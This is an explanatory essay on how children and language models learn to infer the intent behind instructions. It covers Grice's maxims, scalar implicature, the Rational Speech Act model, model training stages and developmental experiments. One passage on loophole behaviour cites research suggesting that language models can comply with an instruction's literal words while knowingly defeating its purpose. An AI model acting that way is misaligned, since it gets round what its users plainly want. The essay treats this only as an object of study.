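# Do language models learn to read the intent behind instructions as children do?

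## Literal and intended meaning, and how children and language models learn

Taken literally, "Put down the tablet" means only to set the tablet on something. A parent who says it to a child nearly always wants the child to stop watching as well. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman once gave this instruction to a five-year-old at home, and the child set the tablet on a table and went on watching videos.

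The literal meaning of a sentence is what its words mean by themselves, apart from who says them and why. The intended meaning is what the speaker wants the listener to understand or do. Pragmatics is the study of how listeners use context to get from the literal meaning to the intended one. Adults make this inference all day, mostly without noticing, but children have to learn how. In some sense, language models have to learn it too. These are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and people instruct them about as loosely as they instruct each other. Whether models learn it as children do depends on what "as children do" means, and defining that requires some vocabulary.

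### What speakers leave unsaid

Most work on intended meaning starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treated talk as a cooperative activity, like mending a car together. People expect each other to contribute what the shared purpose needs at that point, and Grice called this expectation the cooperative principle. He grouped more specific expectations, the maxims, under four headings and gave each heading a parallel from practical work. In the table below, the remarks about tea, the moon and games come from a test for children that *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) adapted for language models. The other examples are Grice's.

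| Maxim | What a listener expects | The same expectation in shared work | A remark that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Enough information for the purpose, and no more | Someone who needs four screws expects four, rather than two or six | "In a cup", from someone whose friend asked how they prefer their tea |
| Quality | Truth, and adequate evidence for it | A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt | "I live on the moon" |
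| Relation | Relevance | A cook in the middle of mixing does not expect a good book | "I know your name", in reply to a question about which games one knows |
| Manner | Clarity, brevity and order | A helper makes plain what they are doing and gets on with it | A review in which a singer "produced a series of sounds" resembling a song |

Listeners can use the maxims to infer what a speaker means but hasn't said. Suppose a stranded driver tells a passer-by that the car is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but the reply would be pointless if they thought it was shut. The driver assumes the passer-by is trying to help, and so infers that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell. Grice called something a speaker conveys in this way, without saying it, an implicature. The speaker must believe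 the implicature for the remark to make sense as a cooperative one, and must expect the listener to be able to work it out. Grice allowed that listeners may grasp an implicature at once, without reasoning step by step, as long as an argument could replace the hunch.

A speaker can also take an implicature back. In the version of the garage example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, the passer-by can add "but I don't know whether it is open" without contradiction, but could not cancel the literal claim that there is a garage in the same way. A speaker can imply something by openly breaking a maxim. Grice's example is a reference letter for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The writer obviously knows more and knows that the reader wants it, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

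Much of the research on children concerns a narrower case. Schaeken, Schouten and Dieussaert (2019), in *Development of Quantitative and Temporal Scalar Implicatures in a Felicity Judgment Task*, imagine the head of a research group who says after a brainstorm, "Some of John's ideas were interesting." Literally, "some" means at least some and possibly all. A listener who takes it to mean "not all" has drawn a scalar implicature, which means inferring from a weaker word that a stronger one does not apply. The inference depends on the alternatives, the things the speaker could have said instead. If every idea had been interesting, the speaker could have said "all", which is more informative. "Some elephants are mammals" sounds odd for the same reason. It is underinformative, meaning that it is true but weaker than the facts allow.

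The inference also depends on an assumption about what the speaker knows. In another of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is weaker than the occasion calls for, as "some" can be, but here the natural conclusion is that the speaker does not know the town. A listener who always took a weak statement to deny a stronger one would get this case wrong.

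In an ad hoc implicature, the contrast comes only from the situation. Suppose there are pictures of two faces, one with glasses and the other with glasses and a hat. A listener who hears "my friend has glasses" infers that the friend is the one without the hat. "Glasses" and "glasses and a hat" aren't standard alternatives in the language, so the listener has to find the contrast by looking at the pictures.

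Requests raise the same problem in a more practical form. Ruytenbeek, in *Indirect Speech Acts*, gives "Open the window" as a direct request. "Could you close the door?" is an indirect request. It is worded as a question about ability, but a listener who only answers "Yes" has misunderstood it. Grice wrote the maxims as though people talked only to exchange information, but he admitted that this was too narrow and that the scheme would have to cover directing what others do. Pragmatic task interpretation extends the scheme in this way. It means working out what task a speaker wants done when the words leave the task open or suggest a different one. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) gives the example "I don't want to see anything on the floor", which names no task, yet most children know what a parent means by it.

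Grice's answer to why people follow the maxims was that they learned to do so in childhood and never lost the habit. He found this answer dull, though adequate at a certain level, so he looked for a rational justification and left the study of how children learn the maxims to others.

### How a language model is made

Many companies keep the details of training secret. But in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions for a whole family of models, so those models are a convenient example.

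Training begins with text prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Olmo 3 was trained this way on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, many of them from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given "Could you close the door?", a base model may produce the rest of a scene from a novel or the next line of a phrasebook.

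Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. Preference tuning follows, using pairs of responses in which people or other models have picked the better one. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) outlines two common ways to use these preferences. In the older one, a form of reinforcement learning, developers first train a separate model to predict the preferences, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. When the preferences come from people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The other method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate model.

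The last stage of Olmo 3's training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes one part of the system generating attempts and another using them to update the model, so that successful attempts become more likely. Developers use this stage heavily for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, called the trace, before they answer. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version that writes a trace first and an Instruct version that answers directly.

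The training stages overlap. Before any instruction tuning, Ettinger and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model on a further 100 billion tokens, in which they deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces. The Instruct version starts from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Researchers who compare a "base" model with a "tuned" one, or a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, are therefore rarely comparing a model that has some experience of instructions or reasoning traces with one that has none.

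A model could learn to read intent at any of these stages. Novels and forums contain many indirect requests and people's responses to them, so text prediction alone provides many examples. Instruction tuning adds examples of replies that take a request as the speaker meant it, and raters presumably prefer such replies. Verifiable rewards are a less obvious source, because a program can count the words in a reply much more easily than it can judge whether the reply is what the person wanted.

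### What a child has to go on

Children learn from far less language. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates a soft upper bound of about a million words heard a month, or 60 million by the age of five. For children who hear little speech, the estimate is nearer 6 million. Recordings in homes give figures of the same order. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over children's first 1,000 days, and the transcripts for eight of the children run to roughly 6 to 27 million words each. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens are about 100,000 times Frank's upper figure for a five-year-old. Although tokens are a little shorter than words, a child who heard a million words a month would still need hundreds of thousands of years to hear that much language.

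Children and language models also learn from different kinds of experience. A child who hears "put it back" is usually holding the object and can see where it belongs. The child and the other people in the room all want something, and a wrong guess brings a correction or at least a sign of annoyance. A model has none of this during text prediction. Frank points out that it works on text cut off from its setting, with no opportunity to intervene. Preference tuning comes closer, and Frank thinks this "interaction training" probably explains why products like ChatGPT respond appropriately in conversation. Still, a rater comparing two finished replies is quite different from a parent waiting for a child to act on a request.

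Researchers disagree about which difference between children and language models matters most. Frank lists three candidates, which may all be true together: knowledge built in by evolution, rich sensory experience, and active social interaction. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) adds the models' architecture. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, presents a framework whose developers emphasize how children learn from what they hear, rather than how much they hear. That may be right, but comparing a child with an ordinary model cannot establish it, because the amount of language, its setting and the learner all differ at once.

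### Four questions

"Do models learn this as children do?" is too broad to test. It combines at least four questions, and a model could resemble a child on one but not the others.

Researchers can test whether models and children find the same things hard, in the same order, by giving both the same items and comparing their scores on each maxim or inference. A shared order hints at a similarity between them, but it may reflect the items more than the learners. For example, recognizing that "in a cup" is an unhelpful answer requires a sense of what the questioner wanted to know. That might be harder for any learner than recognizing that nobody lives on the moon, which requires only one piece of knowledge.

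Researchers can also compare children and language models by testing whether the same changes to a task help both. Developmental psychologists have often altered their tasks to isolate a suspected cause of difficulty. Schaeken and colleagues list several such changes, including mentioning the stronger alternative aloud, asking the child to act instead of judging a sentence true or false, and offering a middle answer for sentences that are true but poor. If a change that supplies a missing ingredient helps children but not a model, the two were probably failing for different reasons. This comparison gives stronger evidence than matching scores because it bears on why a learner fails.

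A correct answer from both a child and a language model does not show that they made the same inference. "Some" may appear alongside "not all" so often in a model's training data that the model can answer without considering the speaker, and a child may reject "some elephants are mammals" simply because it sounds strange. Grice's account suggests two better checks. The inference should disappear when the speaker cancels it and weaken when the speaker has seen only part of the evidence. The second check requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others. If the answer stays the same whatever the speaker knows, it did not come from reasoning about the speaker.

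Ordinary language models do not learn from the same kind of experience as children. Researchers can bring the two closer, for instance with BabyLMs, which are small models trained on at most 10 or 100 million words, or by giving a model a partner and a goal during training. If these models learn to read intent, that would show only that such experience can be enough, since children might still learn to do it in another way.

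### Recovering an intention and acting on it

All four questions also involve the difference between understanding what a speaker wants and wanting to do it. Ullman's five-year-old may have misunderstood the instruction, or may have understood it perfectly well and preferred the video, and what the child did with the tablet is the same in both cases.

Bridgers and colleagues separate the ability to work out what someone wants from the ability to decide whether to comply. Grice's later analysis of commands, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, also allows a listener to recognise a wish without acting on it. Someone who says "Close the door" intends the listener to recognise that the speaker wants it closed and, partly for that reason, to form the intention of closing it. The speaker has the further aim that the listener will actually close it.

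Loophole behaviour, complying with the words of an instruction while knowingly defeating its purpose, depends on the gap between literal and intended meaning. It is fairly demanding because, according to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), the listener must represent their own goals, infer the other person's, and notice both that the two conflict and that the instruction is ambiguous. A child who seems to misunderstand an instruction may therefore understand very well what was meant.

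It is just as easy to mistake a suitable response for evidence that a child or model understood the sentence. A child may close the door because a shivering parent is pointing at it, without understanding what the parent said, and a model may reply suitably to "Could you…" because tuning has attached that reply to the phrase. Pure text prediction does not give base models a habit of carrying out requests, so their failure to do as a user asks is poor evidence about what they can infer. A tuned model's compliance also does not show that tuning taught it to infer intentions, since tuning may only have taught it to act on what the base model could already infer.

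The design of a test therefore affects what it measures. A multiple-choice question about what a speaker meant comes closest to measuring recovery of the intention alone. A task in which the listener has to carry out the instruction also measures compliance, so a listener who fails may have missed the intention or disregarded it.

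## Theories of how listeners infer what a speaker means

Theorists agree that people who hear "some" often conclude "not all", but they have argued for decades about how people reach that conclusion. "Some" is a useful example because the inference is small and common, and theorists can write out every step.

### From "some" to "not all"

A listener who hears "Alex ate some of the cookies" can infer that Alex did not eat them all. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) sets out the usual derivation. The sentence literally leaves open whether Alex ate them all. The speaker could have said "Alex ate all of the cookies", which would have been relevant and more informative. A speaker who knew that to be true would have said it. Assuming the speaker knows whether it is true, the listener concludes that it is false.

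John Stuart Mill made this argument in 1865, before Grice. In a passage that Geurts quotes in *Quantity Implicatures*, a person tells a parent, "I saw some of your children to-day". Mill added that the parent can conclude something about the other children only if the speaker must have known whether he had seen all of them.

A listener who lacks one of these steps will eventually misunderstand. Someone who thought that "some" simply meant "not all" would interpret the cookies example correctly without any inference, but would hear a contradiction in "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do", which is not contradictory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who never thought of "all" would have nothing to compare "some" with and would take it literally. *Complex Inferential Processes Are Needed for Implicature Comprehension* (Mognon, Sprenger and colleagues, 2021) discusses this as one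 influential explanation of why young children miss the implicature.

Relevance matters because speakers don't mention everything they know. If the question was whether Alex had eaten any cookies, "some" is enough to answer it, and the speaker had little reason to say "all". The speaker may also not want to be informative. Alex's loyal sister might avoid "all" to keep Alex out of trouble, and then her choice of words is weak evidence of whether any cookies are left. If the speaker only caught a glimpse of Alex eating, the listener can conclude that the speaker doesn't believe Alex ate them all, but not that the speaker believes some are left. A listener could also notice that "all" would have been the better word for an empty plate without inferring that Alex didn't eat them all. Such a listener might find the remark odd beside an empty plate, but would not use it to decide whether to go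 looking for a cookie.

Swapping one word for a stronger one doesn't cover every case. In Geurts's example, someone asks who is coming to a meeting and hears three names. The listener naturally concludes that nobody else is coming, though no single word in the answer has a stronger alternative. Geurts suggests that the listener instead considers whether the speaker might believe that more people are coming. Presumably the speaker doesn't, because they would have named the others. The same question works for the friend with glasses and no hat.

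### Four explanations of one inference

On Grice's account, the listener looks for a belief or intention that would make the speaker's choice of words cooperative. Allott (2018) notes in *Conversational implicature* that Grice wanted to show how implicatures could arise in principle, and that later theorists tried to model how listeners actually derive them. Grice also noticed that some phrases normally carry an implicature regardless of the occasion. For example, anyone who says that a man is meeting "a woman" this evening normally implies that she isn't his wife or his mother.

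In the linguist Stephen Levinson's theory, "some" implies "not all" by default, through a rule of thumb that what isn't said isn't so, though context can cancel the implication. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, Levinson placed such meanings midway between grammar and what a particular speaker intends. Listeners can reach them without working out the speaker's intention.

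Relevance theory, developed by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, drops the maxims and the cooperative principle. In this theory, listeners look for an interpretation that is worth the effort of finding it, and stop once they have one. They enrich "some" to "not all" only when the looser meaning isn't relevant enough. They use the same strategy for every other implicature, so "some" has no special status. Sperber denies that scalar implicatures exist in the abstract of *The myth of 'scalar implicature'*, and calls the examples "a motley".

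The grammatical account treats the inference as part of the sentence's own meaning. In *Experimental detection of embedded implicatures*, Chemla and Spector describe an optional silent operator that works much like "only". With the operator, "Alex ate some of the cookies" means that Alex ate only some of them. The best argument for this view comes from sentences such as "Cleo believes that some of her shoes have been stolen", which Geurts discusses. Reasoning about what the speaker could have said supports only the conclusion that Cleo isn't convinced all her shoes were stolen. But the sentence can suggest something stronger, that Cleo believes some were not stolen. Placing a silent "only" inside the clause that describes her belief produces this stronger meaning. Geurts replies that most such cases come from ordinary reasoning about speakers combined with other factors, but he concedes that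 "some" occasionally means "some but not all".

Not everyone who built these accounts meant to predict how people behave, so several entries below give what an account most naturally implies.

| Account | Speed | Effort | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grice's reasoning about speakers | Slow if listeners really work through the steps, fast if practice has shortened them | Greater when the speaker's knowledge or purpose is hard to judge | Depends on learning what speakers know and why they choose their words |
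| Levinson's defaults | "Not all" arrives at once, and cancelling it takes longer | Little to draw the inference, more to undo it | Should come soon after a child learns that "some" and "all" form a scale |
| Relevance theory | The looser meaning can come quickly, and "not all" takes longer | Extra effort, which listeners make only when it is worthwhile | Improves as children can process more, and when the situation makes "not all" worth finding |
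| Grammatical account | Depends on how listeners choose between the two readings | The effort of choosing a reading | Requires the silent operator and the right alternatives, but little reasoning about speakers |

Psychologists first tested these predictions by timing people. As Huang and Snedeker (2018) explain in *Some inferences still take time*, a person who calls "Some elephants are mammals" false has taken "some" to imply "not all", and one who calls it true has not. If listeners inferred "not all" by default, they should be quicker to answer "false". Katsos and Cummins conclude that the evidence goes against strong defaults, since listeners generally need effort to infer "not all" and don't infer it where it is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the evidence as more mixed and leaves some room for automatic meanings.

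Even clear evidence against the default account would not rule out any of the others. Katsos and Cummins point out that listeners might still use one mechanism for "some" and another for one-off implicatures. A slow "false" response is also hard to interpret, because a person may draw the inference quickly and then hesitate to reject a sentence that is literally true.

The accounts may be easier to tell apart by their predictions about learning. Mognon and colleagues argue that a child has to consider the speaker's point of view to understand "some", but need not consider the hearer's to use it. If so, understanding "some" should depend on theory of mind, but using it should not. There would be no reason to expect that difference if listeners interpreted "some" by a default that came with the word.

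### The Rational Speech Act model

The derivation from "some" to "not all" is all or nothing: if the premises hold, there are cookies left. The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns it into a calculation with probabilities. The model has three layers. A literal listener knows only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words by considering what the literal listener would make of them. A pragmatic listener hears the words and works backwards to what this speaker probably meant. In Degen's version, the formulas are:

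$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto [u \text{ is true in } m] \cdot P(m)$$

$$S_1(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha \cdot (\ln L_0(m \mid u) - \text{cost}(u))\big)$$

$$L_1(m \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid m) \cdot P(m)$$

*m* is a state of the world and *u* is an utterance. *P(m)* is the probability the listener gave that state before hearing anything, and the bracket is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. α is the speaker's rationality. When it is 0, the speaker chooses utterances at random, and as it rises, the speaker picks the best one more reliably. Cost covers anything that makes an utterance harder to produce, such as length.

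In the simplest case, Alex ate either all of the cookies or some but not all, and the listener thinks the two are equally likely. The speaker can say "some" or "all", with no penalty for either word, and α is 1.

A literal listener who hears "all" is certain that Alex ate them all. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each state a probability of 0.5, because "some" is true in both. When the speaker knows that Alex ate them all, "all" would lead the literal listener to give the right state a probability of 1, and "some" would lead to 0.5. The speaker chooses words in proportion to these probabilities, saying "all" two times in three and "some" one time in three. A speaker who knows that Alex left a few can truthfully say only "some". The pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore weighs 1 × 0.5 for "not all" against 1/3 × 0.5 for "all". Scaled to sum to 1, these weights give "not all"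 a probability of 0.75.

The following table shows what happens when one changes the set-up.

| Set-up | Probability of "not all" after hearing "some" |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.75 |
| Rationality of 4 instead of 1 | 0.94 |
| The speaker cannot say "all" | 0.50 |
| The speaker can also say "some but not all", at no cost | 0.50 |
| The same, but its cost cuts that phrase's weight to a quarter | 0.67 |
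| The listener was already 90% sure that Alex ate them all | 0.19 |

If the speaker's rationality is set to 4, a speaker who knows that Alex ate them all says "some" only one time in 17, so hearing "some" is strong evidence for "not all". If "all" is not an available alternative, the speaker says "some" whether Alex ate only some of them or all of them, and the listener can no longer infer "not all".

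The phrase "some but not all" is an old difficulty for theories of alternatives. Like "all", it is stronger than "some", so a listener who denied every stronger alternative would deny both and contradict themselves. The model avoids this contradiction by using probabilities. Its penalty for longer phrases then restores the implicature, because a speaker who means "not all" often says "some" for brevity.

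In the last row, hearing "some" nearly doubles the probability the listener assigns to "not all", from 0.10 to 0.19, but the listener still thinks Alex probably ate the lot. Degen reports preliminary evidence that people's prior beliefs affect this inference less than such calculations imply.

The model can predict the opposite of the implicature. If the listener is 90% sure that Alex ate them all, and the model applies no penalty for saying "some but not all", then hearing "some" raises that confidence to 98%. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (2022) compares nine variants of the model and shows that many of them predict this kind of reversal.

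Much therefore depends on which alternatives the modeller includes and how heavily the model penalises each one. Degen says that the model is not a theory of alternatives and counts this as a potential advantage, because researchers can use it to test which alternatives people consider. People seem to consider number words, since they find "some" less natural for a small set when "two" and "three" are also available. The drawback is that a modeller who can choose the alternatives after seeing the data can make the model fit many different results.

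Some predictions are harder to adjust afterwards, such as how the number of cookies affects what listeners infer. If a speaker says Alex ate "some" of the cookies, the probability that Alex ate them all should be about 0.11 if there were three and 0.01 if there were ten. The probability drops partly because eating all ten was less likely to begin with, and partly because saying "all" instead of "some" rules out many more possibilities when there are ten. On the older view, which considers only that "all" is stronger than "some", the number of cookies should make no difference.

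### A speaker who has not seen everything

The calculation so far assumes that the speaker knows the facts. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, relaxed that assumption by having the speaker average over every state that might be true. Suppose Laura has three letters and has opened one, which contained a cheque. If she says "all" and is wrong, the literal listener will have given the true state a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a small chance of being wrong rules out "all". Laura will say "some" whatever the other two letters contain, so her listener should not infer "not all".

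Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested whether listeners consider what a speaker knows when they interpret "some". In their online experiment, 50 adults read that letters to Laura's company almost always contain cheques and that three letters had arrived. Laura then said on the phone how many letters she had looked at, and that some of the letters had cheques inside. Participants divided 100 dollars in bets among the possible numbers of cheques. They bet less on three cheques than on two when Laura had looked at all three letters, but not when she had looked at only one or two.

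Participants didn't always accept that Laura was ignorant. Even when she had looked at only two letters, they bet an average of 35 dollars that she knew the exact number. The main analysis excludes trials where the participant's view of her knowledge didn't fit the set-up, so it shows what people infer once they accept that a speaker is uninformed.

A default theorist could say that Laura's ignorance cancelled the default, and a grammatical theorist could say that listeners dropped the silent operator. A second experiment is harder for both theories to explain. Laura had looked at two of the three letters and said that one of the letters had a cheque inside. Participants bet more on one cheque than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two. These bets make sense, because Laura would have said "two" if both opened letters had contained cheques, but the unopened letter might still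 contain one. If listeners either drew the full inference or drew none, they would take "one" to mean either "exactly one" or "at least one", and the bets matched neither meaning.

### From statements to requests

In the formulas, *m* can also be something the speaker wants. Suppose a parent says, "I don't want to see anything on the floor." The child already thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the parent wants a tidy room and a 0.2 probability that the parent only wants a clear floor for vacuuming. The words fit both goals, but a parent who only wanted to vacuum could also have said, "Just get it off the floor, anywhere will do." With no costs and a rationality of 1, that parent would use the first sentence one time in six. A child who hears it should therefore be 96% sure that the parent wants the room tidy, up from the 80% that came from what the child already knew about parents.

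"Could you close the door?" is harder for the basic model to explain. A literal listener would say "Yes" and stay seated, so a speaker who considered only that listener would never use the question to get the door closed. To explain the request, the modeller has to add something, perhaps a convention that such questions count as requests. Models of figurative language face a similar problem, because hyperbole and metaphor are often literally false. *(RSA)^2* (2025) adds a variable for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, so that the listener infers both how the speaker is using the words and what they mean. A similar variable could let a listener consider whether a question is a request.

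### Alternatives from language models

In the examples so far, someone wrote the list of alternatives by hand. That is practical for "some" and "all" but not for ordinary conversation, where a speaker could have said almost anything. *(RSA)^2* instead has base models continue a story from the point where a character starts to speak, and collects 50 possible remarks for each story.

Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) extended this idea in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*. Their systems use a language model to propose alternatives and further calls to language models to judge them, then combine the results using explicit rules from a theory of pragmatics. They tried this on three tasks, none of which used the Rational Speech Act formulas or the inference from "some".

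One task relied on the difference between "Black Bart killed the sheriff" and "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die". The roundabout wording suggests that something about the death was unusual, perhaps that Bart caused it indirectly. The system prompted GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, to describe a typical and an unusual version of the event. It ruled out a version if it found a simpler way to describe it than the speaker's wording. The system chose the intended reading about 80% of the time for both kinds of sentence. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 directly, it was almost perfect on the plain sentences but nearly always chose the typical event for the roundabout ones too. GPT-3.5 could produce the simpler wording when prompted for it, but it didn't use that knowledge when answering directly.

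A broader task used replies that seem to break Grice's maxims. For example, a friend who is asked how Alex's performance went says only, "Alex sang a song." The system checked which maxims the reply might break, proposed explanations and then picked the best of four interpretations. Averaged over three language models, this method was more accurate than asking the models directly, and its choices were closer to those of human participants. But the gain in accuracy came from GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. GPT-4o was the strongest of the three, though well behind the models of late 2026, and it did about as well without the extra steps.

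It isn't clear that the maxims helped much. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried replacing them with irrelevant statements, such as that the reply is relevant to building a house, and also tried removing them. The system beat direct questioning in both cases, though the real maxims gave the best results. When GPT-3.5 had to judge which maxims a reply broke, it flagged nearly all of them, while people were more reluctant to flag any. Tsvilodub and colleagues speculate that a listener may need only a good supply of possible interpretations, without checking maxims first.

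These experiments are good evidence that language models can produce sensible alternatives, because people rated the models' descriptions of events about as natural as matching ones written by the researchers. They are much weaker evidence about how a model working alone interprets a remark, because the researchers designed the reasoning steps and the program enforced them. GPT-4o may do something equivalent internally, or it may have learned the answers in another way.

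### Different routes to the same answer

The same uncertainty applies to people. A listener who has memorised that "some" goes with "not all" and one who reasons about the speaker will both conclude that Alex left some cookies. The Rational Speech Act model doesn't distinguish them, because it specifies what a listener should conclude, and a person can reach that conclusion without doing the arithmetic. Degen describes the model's literal listener as a way to ground the calculation in literal meaning, and doesn't claim that such listeners exist.

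Laura's unopened letters can help tell the two listeners apart, but a right answer isn't conclusive, because a language model could get it from a pattern in ordinary text without representing what anyone knows. People who say they have checked only part of something often go on to admit they aren't sure about the rest. Right answers in unfamiliar situations make this explanation less plausible, particularly if changing only the speaker's knowledge changes the answer.

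Response times offer another kind of evidence about people, but they are hard to apply to language models because a standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether or not it depends on an implicature. The nearest substitute is the trace of a reasoning model, which researchers have begun to examine for signs of defaults.

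## Experiments on how children interpret requests and test questions

Infants can't explain what they think a speaker wants, so psychologists study where they look and what they do. But a child can look or act in the expected way for reasons other than understanding the speaker.

### Infants and toddlers

Looking-time experiments rely on infants' tendency to look longer at events they did not expect. For example, a six-month-old who has watched someone repeatedly grasp the same one of two toys looks longer if that person then grasps the other. In *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication*, Cheung, Xiao and Lai (2012) used this tendency to test whether infants think one person can pass an intention to another. Two women sat behind a toy lion and a toy pig. One spoke for 15 seconds in Japanese, which the infants, from Cantonese-speaking families, didn't understand.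 The other then grasped one of the toys. After three rounds, the woman who had spoken appeared alone and reached for a toy for the first time. The infants looked for an average of 29 seconds when she took the toy her partner had ignored and 18 seconds when she took the one her partner had chosen. They apparently expected the speaker to want the toy that her partner had picked after listening to her.

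Another group of infants saw the woman clap instead of speaking and reacted similarly, looking for 24 seconds in one case and 16 in the other. When she read the same Japanese text aloud from a book, or sat in silence, infants looked for about 20 seconds whichever toy she took later. Cheung and colleagues conclude that 12-month-olds don't automatically treat speech as a message. Someone reading from a book has an obvious reason to talk, so her speech need not reveal what she wants. Cheung and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Martin, Onishi and Vouloumanos, in which a woman who could no longer reach her favourite toy said a nonsense word to someone who could. Infants of the same age expected the listener to take that toy, but they had no such expectation when the woman coughed.

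The infants in the Japanese experiment may have held a simpler belief, such as that people who communicate tend to like the same things. Cheung and colleagues think this is unlikely because the speech came immediately before the grasp, but an infant with that belief would have looked just as long. The researchers also discarded the data from 47 of the 117 infants they tested, mostly because the infants cried or fussed or because the two observers disagreed about where an infant was looking.

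Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello tested 60 children aged 14, 18 and 24 months in *One-year-olds comprehend the communicative intentions behind gestures in a hiding game*. An adult pointed or looked meaningfully at the container that held a hidden toy. To find the toy, the child had to follow the gesture and realise that the adult was telling them where to search. Graefenhain and colleagues (2009) had an adult make such gestures to an assistant while the child watched. Eighteen-month-olds used them to find the toy. For comparison, other children saw the adult stare absent-mindedly at the same place, or extend a finger without addressing anyone.

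Schulze and Tomasello (2015) tested a less direct message in *18-month-olds comprehend indirect communicative acts*. During a game, a child of 18 or 26 months needed a toy that was locked in a container. The experimenter held up a key that both of them knew would open it. Children of both ages took this as an invitation to take the key and open the container. They did not respond that way when the experimenter moved the key by accident or held it up to examine it herself. The key and the child's need for the toy were the same each time, so the children must have noticed that the experimenter was showing them the key. However, the request served the child's own purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how well toddlers recognise a request for something that only the speaker wants.

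### Understanding a request or just doing something

The psychologist Marilyn Shatz recorded five children, aged between 19 and 28 months, playing with their mothers. *Children's comprehension of their mothers' question-directives* (1978) reports that when the mothers wanted something done, all the children responded with action, however subtly their mothers had phrased the request.

Shatz doubted that this showed much understanding. Psychologists assumed that adults needed sophisticated rules to interpret "Can you shut the door?" as a request, and she was reluctant to attribute those rules to a toddler. She proposed that young children tend to respond to speech by doing something. A child who does this will often seem to understand, because so much of what adults say to toddlers calls for action. She tested the idea in two experiments, reported in *On the development of communicative understandings*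 (1978). In *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism* (2021), Marocchini, Di Paola and colleagues describe a game in which an experimenter commented on toys and sometimes made a request such as "Why don't you put the chair in the house?" They treat the two-year-olds' correct responses as evidence of early understanding, whereas Shatz attributed such responses to children's tendency to respond with action.

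An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by saying things that don't call for action. Allen (1983), in *The Utilization of Communicational Cues by One- and Two-Year-Old Children*, did this with 16 children aged 17 to 28 months. While playing with them at home, she mixed instructions and requests such as "Can you eat the apple?" with questions such as "What's that?" The children generally responded appropriately to all of these, so they weren't acting on everything they heard.

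Allen also asked questions that children could answer with words or actions. When asked "What do you wear on your head?" with a hat among the toys, a child could say "hat" or put it on. Children often did both. Pointing made them more likely to look or act, but it made no difference whether the experimenter had just been giving instructions or describing the toys. Familiar wordings also affected their responses, but a child may learn from repetition alone that "Can you…?" usually introduces a task, so a correct response doesn't show that the child worked out what the speaker wanted.

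In *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts*, Kissine, Cano-Chervel and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem with a sentence that isn't a standard way of asking for anything. Their comparison group was 20 typically developing children who were a little over three on average. Each child was dressing a Mr Potato Head toy with an adult, who said, "Oh! He has no hat on!" Thirteen responded correctly to the hint. Later, a second adult said the same words while looking at a magazine, and none of the 13 reached for a hat. The first adult then walked over to the magazine and agreed, "That's true. He has no hat on." This time the children were more likely to mistake the comment for a request.

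Children who habitually responded to speech by acting, or who reached for a hat whenever they heard the word "hat", would have responded to both adults in the same way. The mistakes with the magazine suggest that some children relied partly on who was speaking. They may have reasoned that a remark from the adult they were playing with was about the game, without considering what that adult was looking at.

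### From "Can you?" to hints

"Can you…?" is a conventional request because people use it so often to ask for things that listeners hardly notice the question about ability. A hint such as "He has no hat on!" doesn't use a standard wording, so the listener has to infer the request from the situation.

Even among conventional requests, some forms are harder for children to understand than others. In *Understanding indirect requests*, Leonard, Wilcox and colleagues (1978) asked children aged four to six to judge whether a listener had responded appropriately to a request, so the children's own willingness to obey did not affect the results. The youngest children showed some understanding of "Can you shut the door?" and "Can't you answer the phone?" Only six-year-olds showed any understanding of "Must you play the piano?", which is a request to stop playing.

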